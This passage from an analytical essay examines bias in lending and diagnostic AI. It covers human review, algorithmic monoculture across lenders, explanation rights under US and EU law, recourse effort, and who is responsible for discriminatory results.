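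Doctors may also follow bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did not significantly reduce this drop.

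The form of a model's advice also affects whether people follow its bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked clinicians and lay people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased model recommended the police, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

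### Human review as a safeguard

Institutions often respond to concerns about a model by having a person check its results. This works best when the reviewer has information the model lacks. For instance, a mortgage underwriter can overlook a late payment if the applicant has a good explanation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study of child welfare hotlines as a case of staff using their discretion to correct a model.

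*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm advising them. The researchers then trained a model on additional facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. This model predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately, but the worse judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges may have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others were reacting to something else.

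Many reviewers add little to an algorithm's predictions. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory experiment in which people changed their own predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice did better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The doctors who reviewed the cost-based scores in the Obermeyer study hardly corrected them. A reviewer can therefore fail by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice, and a bank or hospital cannot tell which is happening from a count of overrides.

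Discretion can also bring back the bias a model was supposed to remove. Judges in Albright's bail research departed from recommendations in ways that hurt Black defendants, and *Man and machine* reports that race also predicted departures from algorithmic advice in sentencing. In lending, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

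*Unequal Uncertainty* examines a more selective kind of review, in which a lender asks people to look harder at cases where the model is unsure. A loan officer might rescue an applicant the model has wrongly marked as a bad risk. But the officer might also refuse someone the model would have approved, which the paper describes as the most troubling outcome. Minority applicants might face more human discretion than others under this kind of review, because they more often have the thin credit files that make scores unreliable.

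An institution should test the loan officers or doctors who review its model's advice, just as it tests the model. It can record each override with the reason, hide names and photographs where they are irrelevant, and compare how often reviewers help or hurt similar people from different groups. It can also include some cases where the model's advice is known to be wrong, to see whether reviewers notice.

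### Whether a less biased model should replace people

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019) that algorithms can avoid biases that distort human judgment. He relies on a bail study in which a model could have reduced crime by up to about a quarter while detaining the same number of defendants. Orly Lobel, a law professor, makes a broader case for using technology to promote equality in *The Equality Machine* (2022). She wants critics to compare a model with the people it would replace rather than with a perfect decision-maker.

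This argument is hard to reject when the comparison is fair and the model does better for the disadvantaged group without doing worse for anyone else. If loan officers refuse 20% of Black applicants who would repay, and a model would refuse 12%, the bank could avoid some of that harm by using the model, and the fact that the officers are human does not excuse keeping them in charge.

The premise that the model is less biased needs evidence, and it may be true on one measure but false on another. For example, the fully automated lender that Coots and colleagues audited undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their risk. Some people may also make better decisions than the model even if the average person doesn't. If a few radiologists find more cancers than the software in every group of patients, replacing the whole department would waste their skill. In mortgage lending,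 the remaining bias in approvals may be so small that replacing underwriters would achieve little.

Others hold that some decisions require a human judge no matter how accurate the model is, and Eggert's argument about moral receptiveness implies the same. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adds that people labeled high-risk by a prediction tool may suffer stigma and strongly prefer human discretion. But a preference for a human decision is weaker than an entitlement to one, and an applicant may reasonably ask how much extra risk of wrongful refusal she should accept to have a human decide. If the entitlement exists for her benefit, she should be able to give it up and let the model decide.

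A lender that lets a model approve loans and has a person review every refusal can still discriminate. Suppose the model refuses 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, and reviewers reverse 30% of the white refusals and 10% of the Black ones. The refusal rates fall to 7% and 18%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 11. Nobody is worse off than under the model alone, but a Black applicant can fairly object that reviewers reversed white applicants' refusals at three times the rate. This kind of review is defensible only if the lender checks who benefits from it.

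The case for replacing people with software is weaker in diagnosis than in lending, because a hospital can usually keep the doctor and add the software. If the two together find more disease in every group, the hospital should use them even if the gap between groups widens at first. It should then try to find out why some patients gained less than others, starting with whether their doctors are ignoring good advice from the software.

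## When many institutions rely on the same model

An applicant refused by one bank can try another. She has a fresh chance if the second bank judges applicants in its own way, but she will probably get the same answer if it uses the same model. Comparing a model with one bank's loan officers misses this effect. Researchers call reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

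### Creel and Hellman's argument

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin with a single loan refusal. They call a decision arbitrary if it does not serve the lender's own aims. In their example, the few Williams College graduates in the training data happen to have defaulted, so the model gives a lower score to everyone who went there. A graduate who would have repaid loses a loan, and the lender loses a good customer. Refusing her because of her race would wrong her, but Creel and Hellman argue that this mistake alone does not, because a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently and every method of selection makes some mistakes.

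Suppose every lender uses this model, so the graduate cannot borrow anywhere. Being shut out of a whole area of opportunity can restrict a person's freedom or lower her place in society, and Creel and Hellman hold that such an exclusion needs a justification. If the model is arbitrary, the exclusion has none, because the model does not even help the lenders. An accurate model helps them, but if the exclusion is severe enough, their profits may not justify it either. Her complaint is therefore about the exclusion, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes a possible justification.

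The same thing can happen without a common supplier, because models that rival firms train on the same records may learn the same accidental patterns. The people they exclude may have no protected characteristic in common. A model can have equal error rates for men and women and still refuse the same individuals repeatedly.

### Five lenders and one applicant

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they share one model, it is 1 in 10. The table shows the results for 100,000 good applicants who apply to all five lenders. In the middle column, half of each lender's mistakes come from a flaw in records they all use.

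| | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals by each lender | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People refused at least once | About 41,000 | About 27,500 | 10,000 |
| People refused by all five | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Every lender has the same wrongful refusal rate in all three cases, so a regulator who examined lenders one at a time would see no difference.

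Real lenders fall somewhere in between. *Credit Scores* (2024) explains that US lenders report loans to three credit bureaus and mostly use two brands of score, FICO and VantageScore. Lenders can add their own information and set their own cut-offs. Scores also vary between bureaus, and Creel and Hellman quote a 2014 article in which the gap was at least 50 points for 29% of consumers. According to the article, this is a sign that many scores are arbitrary, but the differences also give someone with a bad score at one bureau a reason to try a lender that uses another.

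Different models often reach similar judgments too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 0.3% if the rankings had been independent, and 75% if all the firms had shared a single ranking. However, some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job, and good recruiters would also have rejected them.

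### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a model can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the model is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's main case, two firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose two lenders each have money for one more loan. Three businesses apply, but only one would repay. A loan officer ranks that business first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The shared model ranks it first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

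If both lenders use the model, they lend to its top two choices, so the good business gets a loan 85% of the time. If each relies on its own officer, the first lender picks the good business 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second lender's officer judges independently and picks the good business 70% of the time (60% of the time it is the officer's first choice, and 10% of the time it comes second to the business that already has a loan). The good business therefore gets a loan 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time.

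Each lender would still choose the model. If its rival uses the model, a lender gets the good borrower 42.5% of the time by using it too, and 40.5% of the time by relying on its officer. Sharing the model would improve their combined results only if it ranked the good borrower first more than 76% of the time.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, there is no loss. The theorem shows that lenders could harm themselves this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

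### Whether sharing a model leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the problem is smaller than critics fear. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. With separate rankings, someone could go without a job even though every firm ranked her second.

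Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result changes if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. More people would then get in under separate models, but only because there would be more places. They say their reply also applies to credit "to a first approximation", since lenders have limited money and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

That approximation is doubtful for many loans, because a lender with money to spare still refuses applicants it expects to lose money on. In the five-lender example, the lenders would have no reason to move down the list to the 10,000 good applicants whom the shared model rejects.

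But separate models also give people who will default more chances to borrow. If each lender wrongly approves 40% of them, a shared model blocks 60% from borrowing, while five independent models block only 8%. The lenders would lose money and might tighten their cut-offs or raise their rates, which would hurt some good borrowers. The five-lender arithmetic therefore overstates what applicants would gain from lenders using different models.

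Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that sharing a model makes a whole racial group more likely to be shut out. If every available model were extremely biased against one group or another, a shared model would certainly exclude a group. If no model had such a bias, a shared model could not exclude a whole group, but separate models still might. Bias in a single model may also be easier to find and remove.

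Some applicants gain from a shared model. Peng and Garg (2023) find in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that one can make a person more likely to get her first choice but less likely to get any place. For example, a borrower whom every lender approves can take the cheapest offer.

Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared model may stop people from learning. If it always picks whoever looks best today, nobody discovers which people it underrates. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms with separate information identified the best candidates more reliably than firms with one shared source of similar quality. If every lender refuses the same kind of applicant, none will find out that the model is wrong.

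### Four million job applications

The best large dataset comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models judge applicants by how they play online games. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were very likely to reject those applications.

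Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected the average share of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the same assumptions. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. But the rate of total rejection was also higher than chance for every other number of applications, even after the researchers allowed for each position's own rejection rate.

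Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. This fits the theory that a shared supplier makes rejections cluster, but the experimenters had made the applicants similarly appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which alone would make some of them fail repeatedly.

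The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. However, applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study also found that the selection rate for Black applicants passed the four-fifths test across all positions combined but failed it by a statistically significant margin at 10.6% of the positions examined separately. A supplier that reports one adverse impact ratio for all its client banks could likewise hide a disparity at some of them.

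### What is known about shared credit scores

The hiring study is relevant to credit because most of the repeated rejections came from different models. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each employer, but it used largely the same games and kept each person's results for 330 days. Lenders similarly build different models on the same credit files.

The study cannot show how often lenders repeat each other's mistakes. It did not measure which applicants would have done the job well, so it cannot distinguish shared mistakes from correct rejections, and even perfect models would all reject the same unsuitable people. Loans also differ from jobs because someone who cannot get a cheap loan may find an expensive one, so a repeated error may raise her interest rate instead of denying her credit.

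Direct evidence on credit scores concerns their accuracy. *Credit Scores* reports that a machine learning model trained on the same credit report information as a widely used score predicted default substantially better. Some of that score's errors are therefore avoidable, and lenders who rely on it may all make the same ones. Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore, one of the two main brands, was less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. An applicant with a misleading score faces the same problem at any other lender that buys that score.

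Neither study followed refused applicants from one lender to the next, so neither can show how many people a faulty score shuts out of credit altogether. For hiring, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators get comparable records from suppliers, which often hold one person's results at many firms. Suppliers of lending models may have similar records.

### Second opinions from the same system

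Hedden and Raghavan's reply about fixed places mostly does not apply to diagnosis, because one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another patient. They leave medicine to later research.

Patients often guard against a mistaken diagnosis by asking another doctor. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a research review, explains that a second opinion can confirm a diagnosis or cast doubt on it if the doctors reach their views independently. If two hospitals run the same software on the same X-ray, and both radiologists defer to it, the second opinion adds nothing. If the software misses a tumour, it may also miss it on next year's X-ray.

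If one system is clearly better than the others, using different systems means that some patients get a less accurate reading. Suppose the best system misses 5% of tumours and two others each miss 10%, independently of each other. A patient who gets only one reading is better off with the best system. With two readings, using the best system twice still misses 5%, while using both weaker systems misses only 1%. Hospitals could use the best system for first readings and a different one for second opinions. The second doctor should at least know which software the first one used.

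Models from different companies may have the same weaknesses if they were developed with data from similar patients. Creel and Hellman cite research showing that developers of medical models have drawn their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared dermatology models with dermatologists on the same images. The models were more likely to all be right or all be wrong when the skin was darker, whereas the dermatologists' agreement did not vary with skin tone. A second model may therefore help patients with darker skin less than it helps others. Overall, though, the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models', so a second doctor's judgment is not fully independent either.

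Better models may not help the people whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues also followed commercial systems that recognise speech, facial emotions and the sentiment of text. When one system improved, only about 10% of its gains were on cases that all the other systems had got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

### Testing the remedies

Creel and Hellman would bar any one company's models from dominating lending, but accept that this is not enough if rival companies train their models on the same data. Their main proposal is for lenders to choose at random among models that are about equally accurate. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse a different 10% of good applicants. If five lenders each pick one of the models at random for each application, an applicant whom one model rejects has a 1 in 32 chance of being refused by all five. One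 in five good applicants is in that position, so 1 in 160 is refused everywhere, compared with 1 in 10 if all the lenders used the same model.

Each lender still wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, and those people have to keep applying. Random choice makes less sense in diagnosis, where a hospital can run both models and have a doctor look closely at any disagreement.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several accurate models on one dataset so that they seldom all fail the same person. This can work when the errors come from chance in the training process, but not when the data contain nobody like that person. If 1 in 1,000 borrowers has an unusual but reliable kind of income, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then refuse such people. With 5,000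 records, the chance falls below 1%. But more records of past loans will not help if lenders have always refused these applicants.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many models into one, for example by averaging their scores. In their hiring simulations, this combined model chose slightly better candidates than separate models did, and an ordinary shared model did worst. They admit it may be impractical to build. In lending, a combined model would make fewer mistakes, but anyone it wrongly rejected would again be turned down by every lender using it.

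In lending, gathering new information about applicants looks more promising than building more models on the same files. A lender that can recognise good borrowers whom its rivals overlook gains their business, and Hedden and Raghavan expect this incentive to limit the harm from shared models. Lenders have the least incentive to find good borrowers among people who want small loans, because checking them properly may cost more than the loans would earn.

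## Giving reasons and a way to contest the decision

If several lenders refuse the same applicant, the cause may be one mistake in a credit file they all use. She can't correct it until someone tells her what counted against her. Even if a lender's or hospital's model were accurate, most of the reasons for explaining its decisions would remain.

### Whether an accurate model still needs explaining

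The most practical use of an explanation is to expose errors. Greater accuracy makes errors rarer, but a model that predicts default very well can still refuse a woman because a credit bureau mixed up her file with a stranger's. If the refusal letter mentions an unpaid car loan and she has never owned a car, she knows what to dispute. Similarly, a patient whose cancer the hospital missed can ask whether the radiologist had her earlier scans.

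Explanations might also expose discrimination, which even an accurate model can produce, as the cost-predicting software in the Obermeyer study did.

An applicant may also want to know what to change before she applies again. She needs this advice most if the model is accurate, because the lender will keep refusing her until her finances improve. A patient has little use for such advice, because changing the software's inputs won't remove a tumour. She needs to know about treatment instead.

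Others think people are owed a justification regardless of what they do with it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to be able to speak up for their own interests when institutions have power over them. A stronger view is that a bank should justify a refusal even to an applicant who will never apply again. If the bank offers its accuracy as the justification, saying that people with records like hers default too often, she can't assess that claim until the bank tells her which parts of her record it means.

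The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions three kinds of explanation: information about the training data, audits of the system's accuracy, and the factors that mattered most in one person's case. Only the last would help an applicant discover that her file lists a stranger's car loan by mistake.

### Principal reasons in American refusal letters

A US lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score does not satisfy Regulation B, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. In the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, even if she cannot see how they relate to repayment.

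The lender does not have to tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. Under the commentary, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant may therefore learn that her income was a problem without learning how much more she would need.

Finding the principal reasons is easy with a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. It is harder with a complex model, where the effect of one input depends on the others. A common solution is SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe it in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. Suppose low income alone would raise an applicant's predicted risk by 2 percentage points, heavy debt alone by 4, and both together by 12. Income adds 2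 points if counted first and 8 (12 minus 4) if counted after debt, so its share is the average, 5. Debt adds 4 or 10, so its share is 7. With more inputs, the program averages over all possible orders or a sample of them.

The lender also has to decide whom to compare the applicant with. Under the CFPB's commentary, it may use either applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. In this invented example, the model's output is divided into points, higher numbers are better, the pass mark is 60, and the lender gives two reasons.

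| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from those just above | Shortfall from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 21 | 28 | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| Amount of debt | 14 | 18 | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 7 | 16 | 1 | 10 |
| Types of credit used | 7 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 48 | 61 | 79 | 13 | 31 |

The first comparison gives her payment record and debt as the reasons. The second gives the length of her credit history and the types of credit she has used. The commentary allows either method. However, the first letter suggests that she should catch up on payments and pay off debt, while the second suggests that she should wait and use more types of credit. The first is more useful to her because it compares her with people who were only just approved.

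### Which federal guidance still stands

The CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the listed reasons are not the real ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It said that such withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that it should not rely on the guidance during its review (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*).

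Regulation B and its commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models, but lenders and applicants no longer have the bureau's plain statement of how the rule applies to AI. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the regulator of national banks does not address loan refusals that come without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

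An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental records. A separate federal law on credit reporting requires lenders to disclose that they relied on information from an outside source. Colorado will require more from January 1, 2027, when banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

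### Two European rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when software alone can make a decision that significantly affects someone. Where the law allows such decisions, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision rests on a contract or on their consent, they can also give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these rights in two cases about credit scores.

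In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court feared that, if this argument were accepted, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

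Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains that, under the CJEU's case law, a credit agency makes an automated decision itself when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. If a lender buys its scores, the applicant can therefore take her questions to the agency, which knows how the score was produced.

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should also receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check these, the expert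 also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU put more emphasis on whether she could understand the answer. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

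European applicants can therefore ask how a factor affected the decision, which American lenders don't have to explain. EU consumer credit rules that have applied since November 20, 2026 go further. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that they cover any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision, though a review helps little if the reviewer seldom corrects the model's mistakes.

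### The effort needed to reverse a refusal

Recourse means the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. Some changes that would alter a score are useless as recourse because the applicant can't make them, such as being ten years older. Others may be harder for one group to make than for another.

Equal error rates don't rule out such a difference. Suppose a lender approves scores of 60 or more and wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 good borrowers among both men and women. The wrongly refused men score 57 on average, and the wrongly refused women score 51. If every additional $100 of monthly income adds a point, the men need an average of $300 more a month to be approved, and the women need $900. The error rates are the same because each wrongful refusal counts equally, however far the score is below 60.

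Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, a paper from July, measure this burden as the least effort that would get a refused applicant approved. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, and ignoring limits on what people can change, the effort is

$$c=\frac{g}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2/k_j}}$$

where g is the gap between the applicant's total and the cut-off, w_j is the weight of input j, and k_j is how hard that input is to change. An input that nobody can change gets an enormous k, so it contributes almost nothing to the sum.

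Fang and colleagues used 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, in which men and women had almost the same default rates and credit scores. They trained models to satisfy three common fairness measures, including equal approval rates and equal error rates. Under each measure, the women the model refused needed more effort to get approved than the men it refused, but the size of the difference varied a lot between the five runs.

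The researchers then added a penalty for unequal effort during training. The strongest penalty reduced the gap by about 60% and hardly affected prediction accuracy. A second version allowed for knock-on effects. For example, a smaller loan is also a smaller share of the home's value. This version reduced the gap by more than 90%, but made predictions worse and increased losses. The lender's return for the risk it took fell under both versions but remained positive. A US lender would face the usual legal doubts about using borrowers' sex during training.

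Lenders had made all the mortgage loans, so the "refused" applicants are borrowers whom the model would have turned down. The results also depend on how hard the researchers assume each change to be. For one applicant with an income of $92,000, the program produced five plans, all of which required a co-borrower. One plan required about $7,000 more income and another about $99,000 more, yet the calculated efforts were 0.1587 and 0.1602. The first plan required a larger improvement in her credit score, but few people would find the two plans about equally hard.

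Fang and colleagues accept that an effort gap is not unfair in itself, because one group's refused applicants may be riskier. They sensibly treat the gap as a reason to ask whether the lender could reduce the burden without weakening its assessment of risk. If the lender can do so cheaply and does nothing, women can complain that it has made getting credit after a refusal harder for them than necessary.

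### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

In medicine, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Good evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify using them. Plausible explanations can also mislead. Doctors once gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths, until a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

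The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch object that doctors who rely on an opaque model can't give patients the information they need to take part in decisions about their care. This objection is strongest when the model recommends a treatment, because the recommendation may depend on a judgment about what matters to the patient. If the model only estimates the chance that a shadow on a scan is cancer, the doctor can still explain what a biopsy involves and what might happen if the patient waits. To decide whether to have the biopsy, the patient needs to know how often the model is right about people like her more than she needs to know how it works.

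Doctors also have reason to want to understand a model because testing can miss dangerous errors. In an American project in the 1990s, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care. A test on similar records would have confirmed the pattern, but using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules.

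London can reply that accuracy on old records does not prove that a model is safe to use. A trial might have revealed the danger, but reading the model's rules did so without putting anyone at risk. This supports choosing a readable model when it is about as accurate as an opaque one, but gives less support to explanations that a developer adds to an opaque model afterwards. In the Jabbour study, showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used did not significantly protect them from its bad advice.

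London's argument also applies only if someone has proved that the model is accurate. If nobody has tested an X-ray model on women, a hospital can't tell a female patient that the model's accuracy makes an explanation unnecessary.

Patients may not learn that a hospital used AI. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, and gives those people a right to an explanation of the system's role. But both provisions apply only to Annex III uses, which leaves out most diagnostic software. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions seldom apply either, because a radiologist normally makes the diagnosis. If software significantly affected a patient's care without human review, the hospital would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis, because the decision would use health data.

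American rules vary by state. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A 2024 California law covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. It does not require a hospital to mention software that helped read an X-ray.

A patient can do little with a notice in which the hospital states only that it uses AI. A patient whose cancer the hospital missed would want to know whether the software flagged the tumour and whether the radiologist saw the flag. With those facts, she could ask for a second reading of her other scans.

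### Why one person's reasons seldom reveal discrimination

Suppose a lender refuses 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of 1,000 white ones, and every refusal letter truthfully gives high debt as the main reason. Someone with all the records can see that the lender refuses Black applicants twice as often as white ones, but none of the 600 people refused can see this from their own letter.

The same is true of errors in the scores. When the model in the Coots audit overestimated a woman's risk, she could have received an accurate account of every factor in her score and still not discovered the mistake, because the evidence was in the repayments of thousands of other borrowers. In a hospital, an image showing which parts of a scan influenced the software's result doesn't show a woman whether the software misses more tumours in women than in men.

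Occasionally a reason is suspicious by itself. An applicant who learned that a lender had marked her down for her college's default rate could object immediately. But the lender's letter would have to state its reasons accurately, and Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's letters did not.

Explanations can also hide discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which people deliberately fooled SHAP and a similar method, so that a discriminatory model appeared to rely on harmless factors. They conclude that explanations a developer generates afterwards can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They also cite evidence that such explanations are less reliable for minorities, who may therefore get worse advice about what to correct or change.

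An auditor can learn more from the reasons for many refusals than from the reasons for one. If a short credit history is a principal reason in 40% of refusals of Black applicants and 15% of refusals of white applicants, the lender knows which input to examine first. It could then test whether other data, such as rent payment records, would identify more applicants who would repay.

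## Establishing who answers for a discriminatory result

An auditor who finds a discriminatory pattern in a lender's refusals still has to establish who is responsible for it. A credit bureau supplied the files, a company built the model, the bank chose to use it, and an employee sent the letters. When a hospital uses AI for diagnosis, the people involved also include the radiologist who read the image. Each party can usually point to another that had more influence on the result.

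### Cause, blame, explanation and repair

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused a result, who deserves blame for it, who must explain it, or who must pay for it or put it right. These may be different parties. A developer that trained an X-ray model mostly on images of men may have caused the model to miss a woman's tumour, but the developer deserves blame only if it could have known better. The patient will ask her doctor for an explanation, although the doctor had no part in the training, and the hospital's insurer may pay.

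Institutions can repair harm before anyone decides who is to blame. The US transplant network gave Black kidney patients credit for waiting time they had lost to a race-based formula, without first determining which doctor or laboratory was at fault.

Even the cause of one person's injury can be hard to establish. Suppose software misses 15 of every 100 tumours in women, and a version trained on more images of women would have caught five of those 15. Each of the 15 women has a one in three chance of having been harmed by the shortage of training images. American courts normally require a patient to show that a fault more likely than not caused her injury, so on this evidence alone all 15 would lose, including the five who were harmed.

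Software can make this problem easier to solve because its past decisions can be rerun, unlike a loan officer's judgment. The developer can run the better version on the old X-rays and see which five tumours it flags. A lender can rerun the applications it refused to identify who would have got a loan. In the earlier example, a fairer model raised approvals of Black applicants from 420 to 486 per 1,000. If it approves everyone the original approved, it would also have approved 66 of the 580 people refused, or 11%.

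### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither of them could predict, since its behaviour depends on the data it has processed and nobody can read what it has stored. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust, so society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic,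 or face a gap in responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, which can harm patients financially and emotionally. Matthias thinks the programmer has done everything possible and cannot justly be blamed for the false alarms. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the purpose, because the software is meant for rural areas that have no experienced pathologist.

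The argument is weaker for most models that banks and hospitals use. Matthias relies heavily on machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. A loan or X-ray model usually stays fixed between updates, so its developer can test the version that customers will use. A radiologist also checks most X-rays, although not the normal breast scans that Vara's software may now report without direct review.

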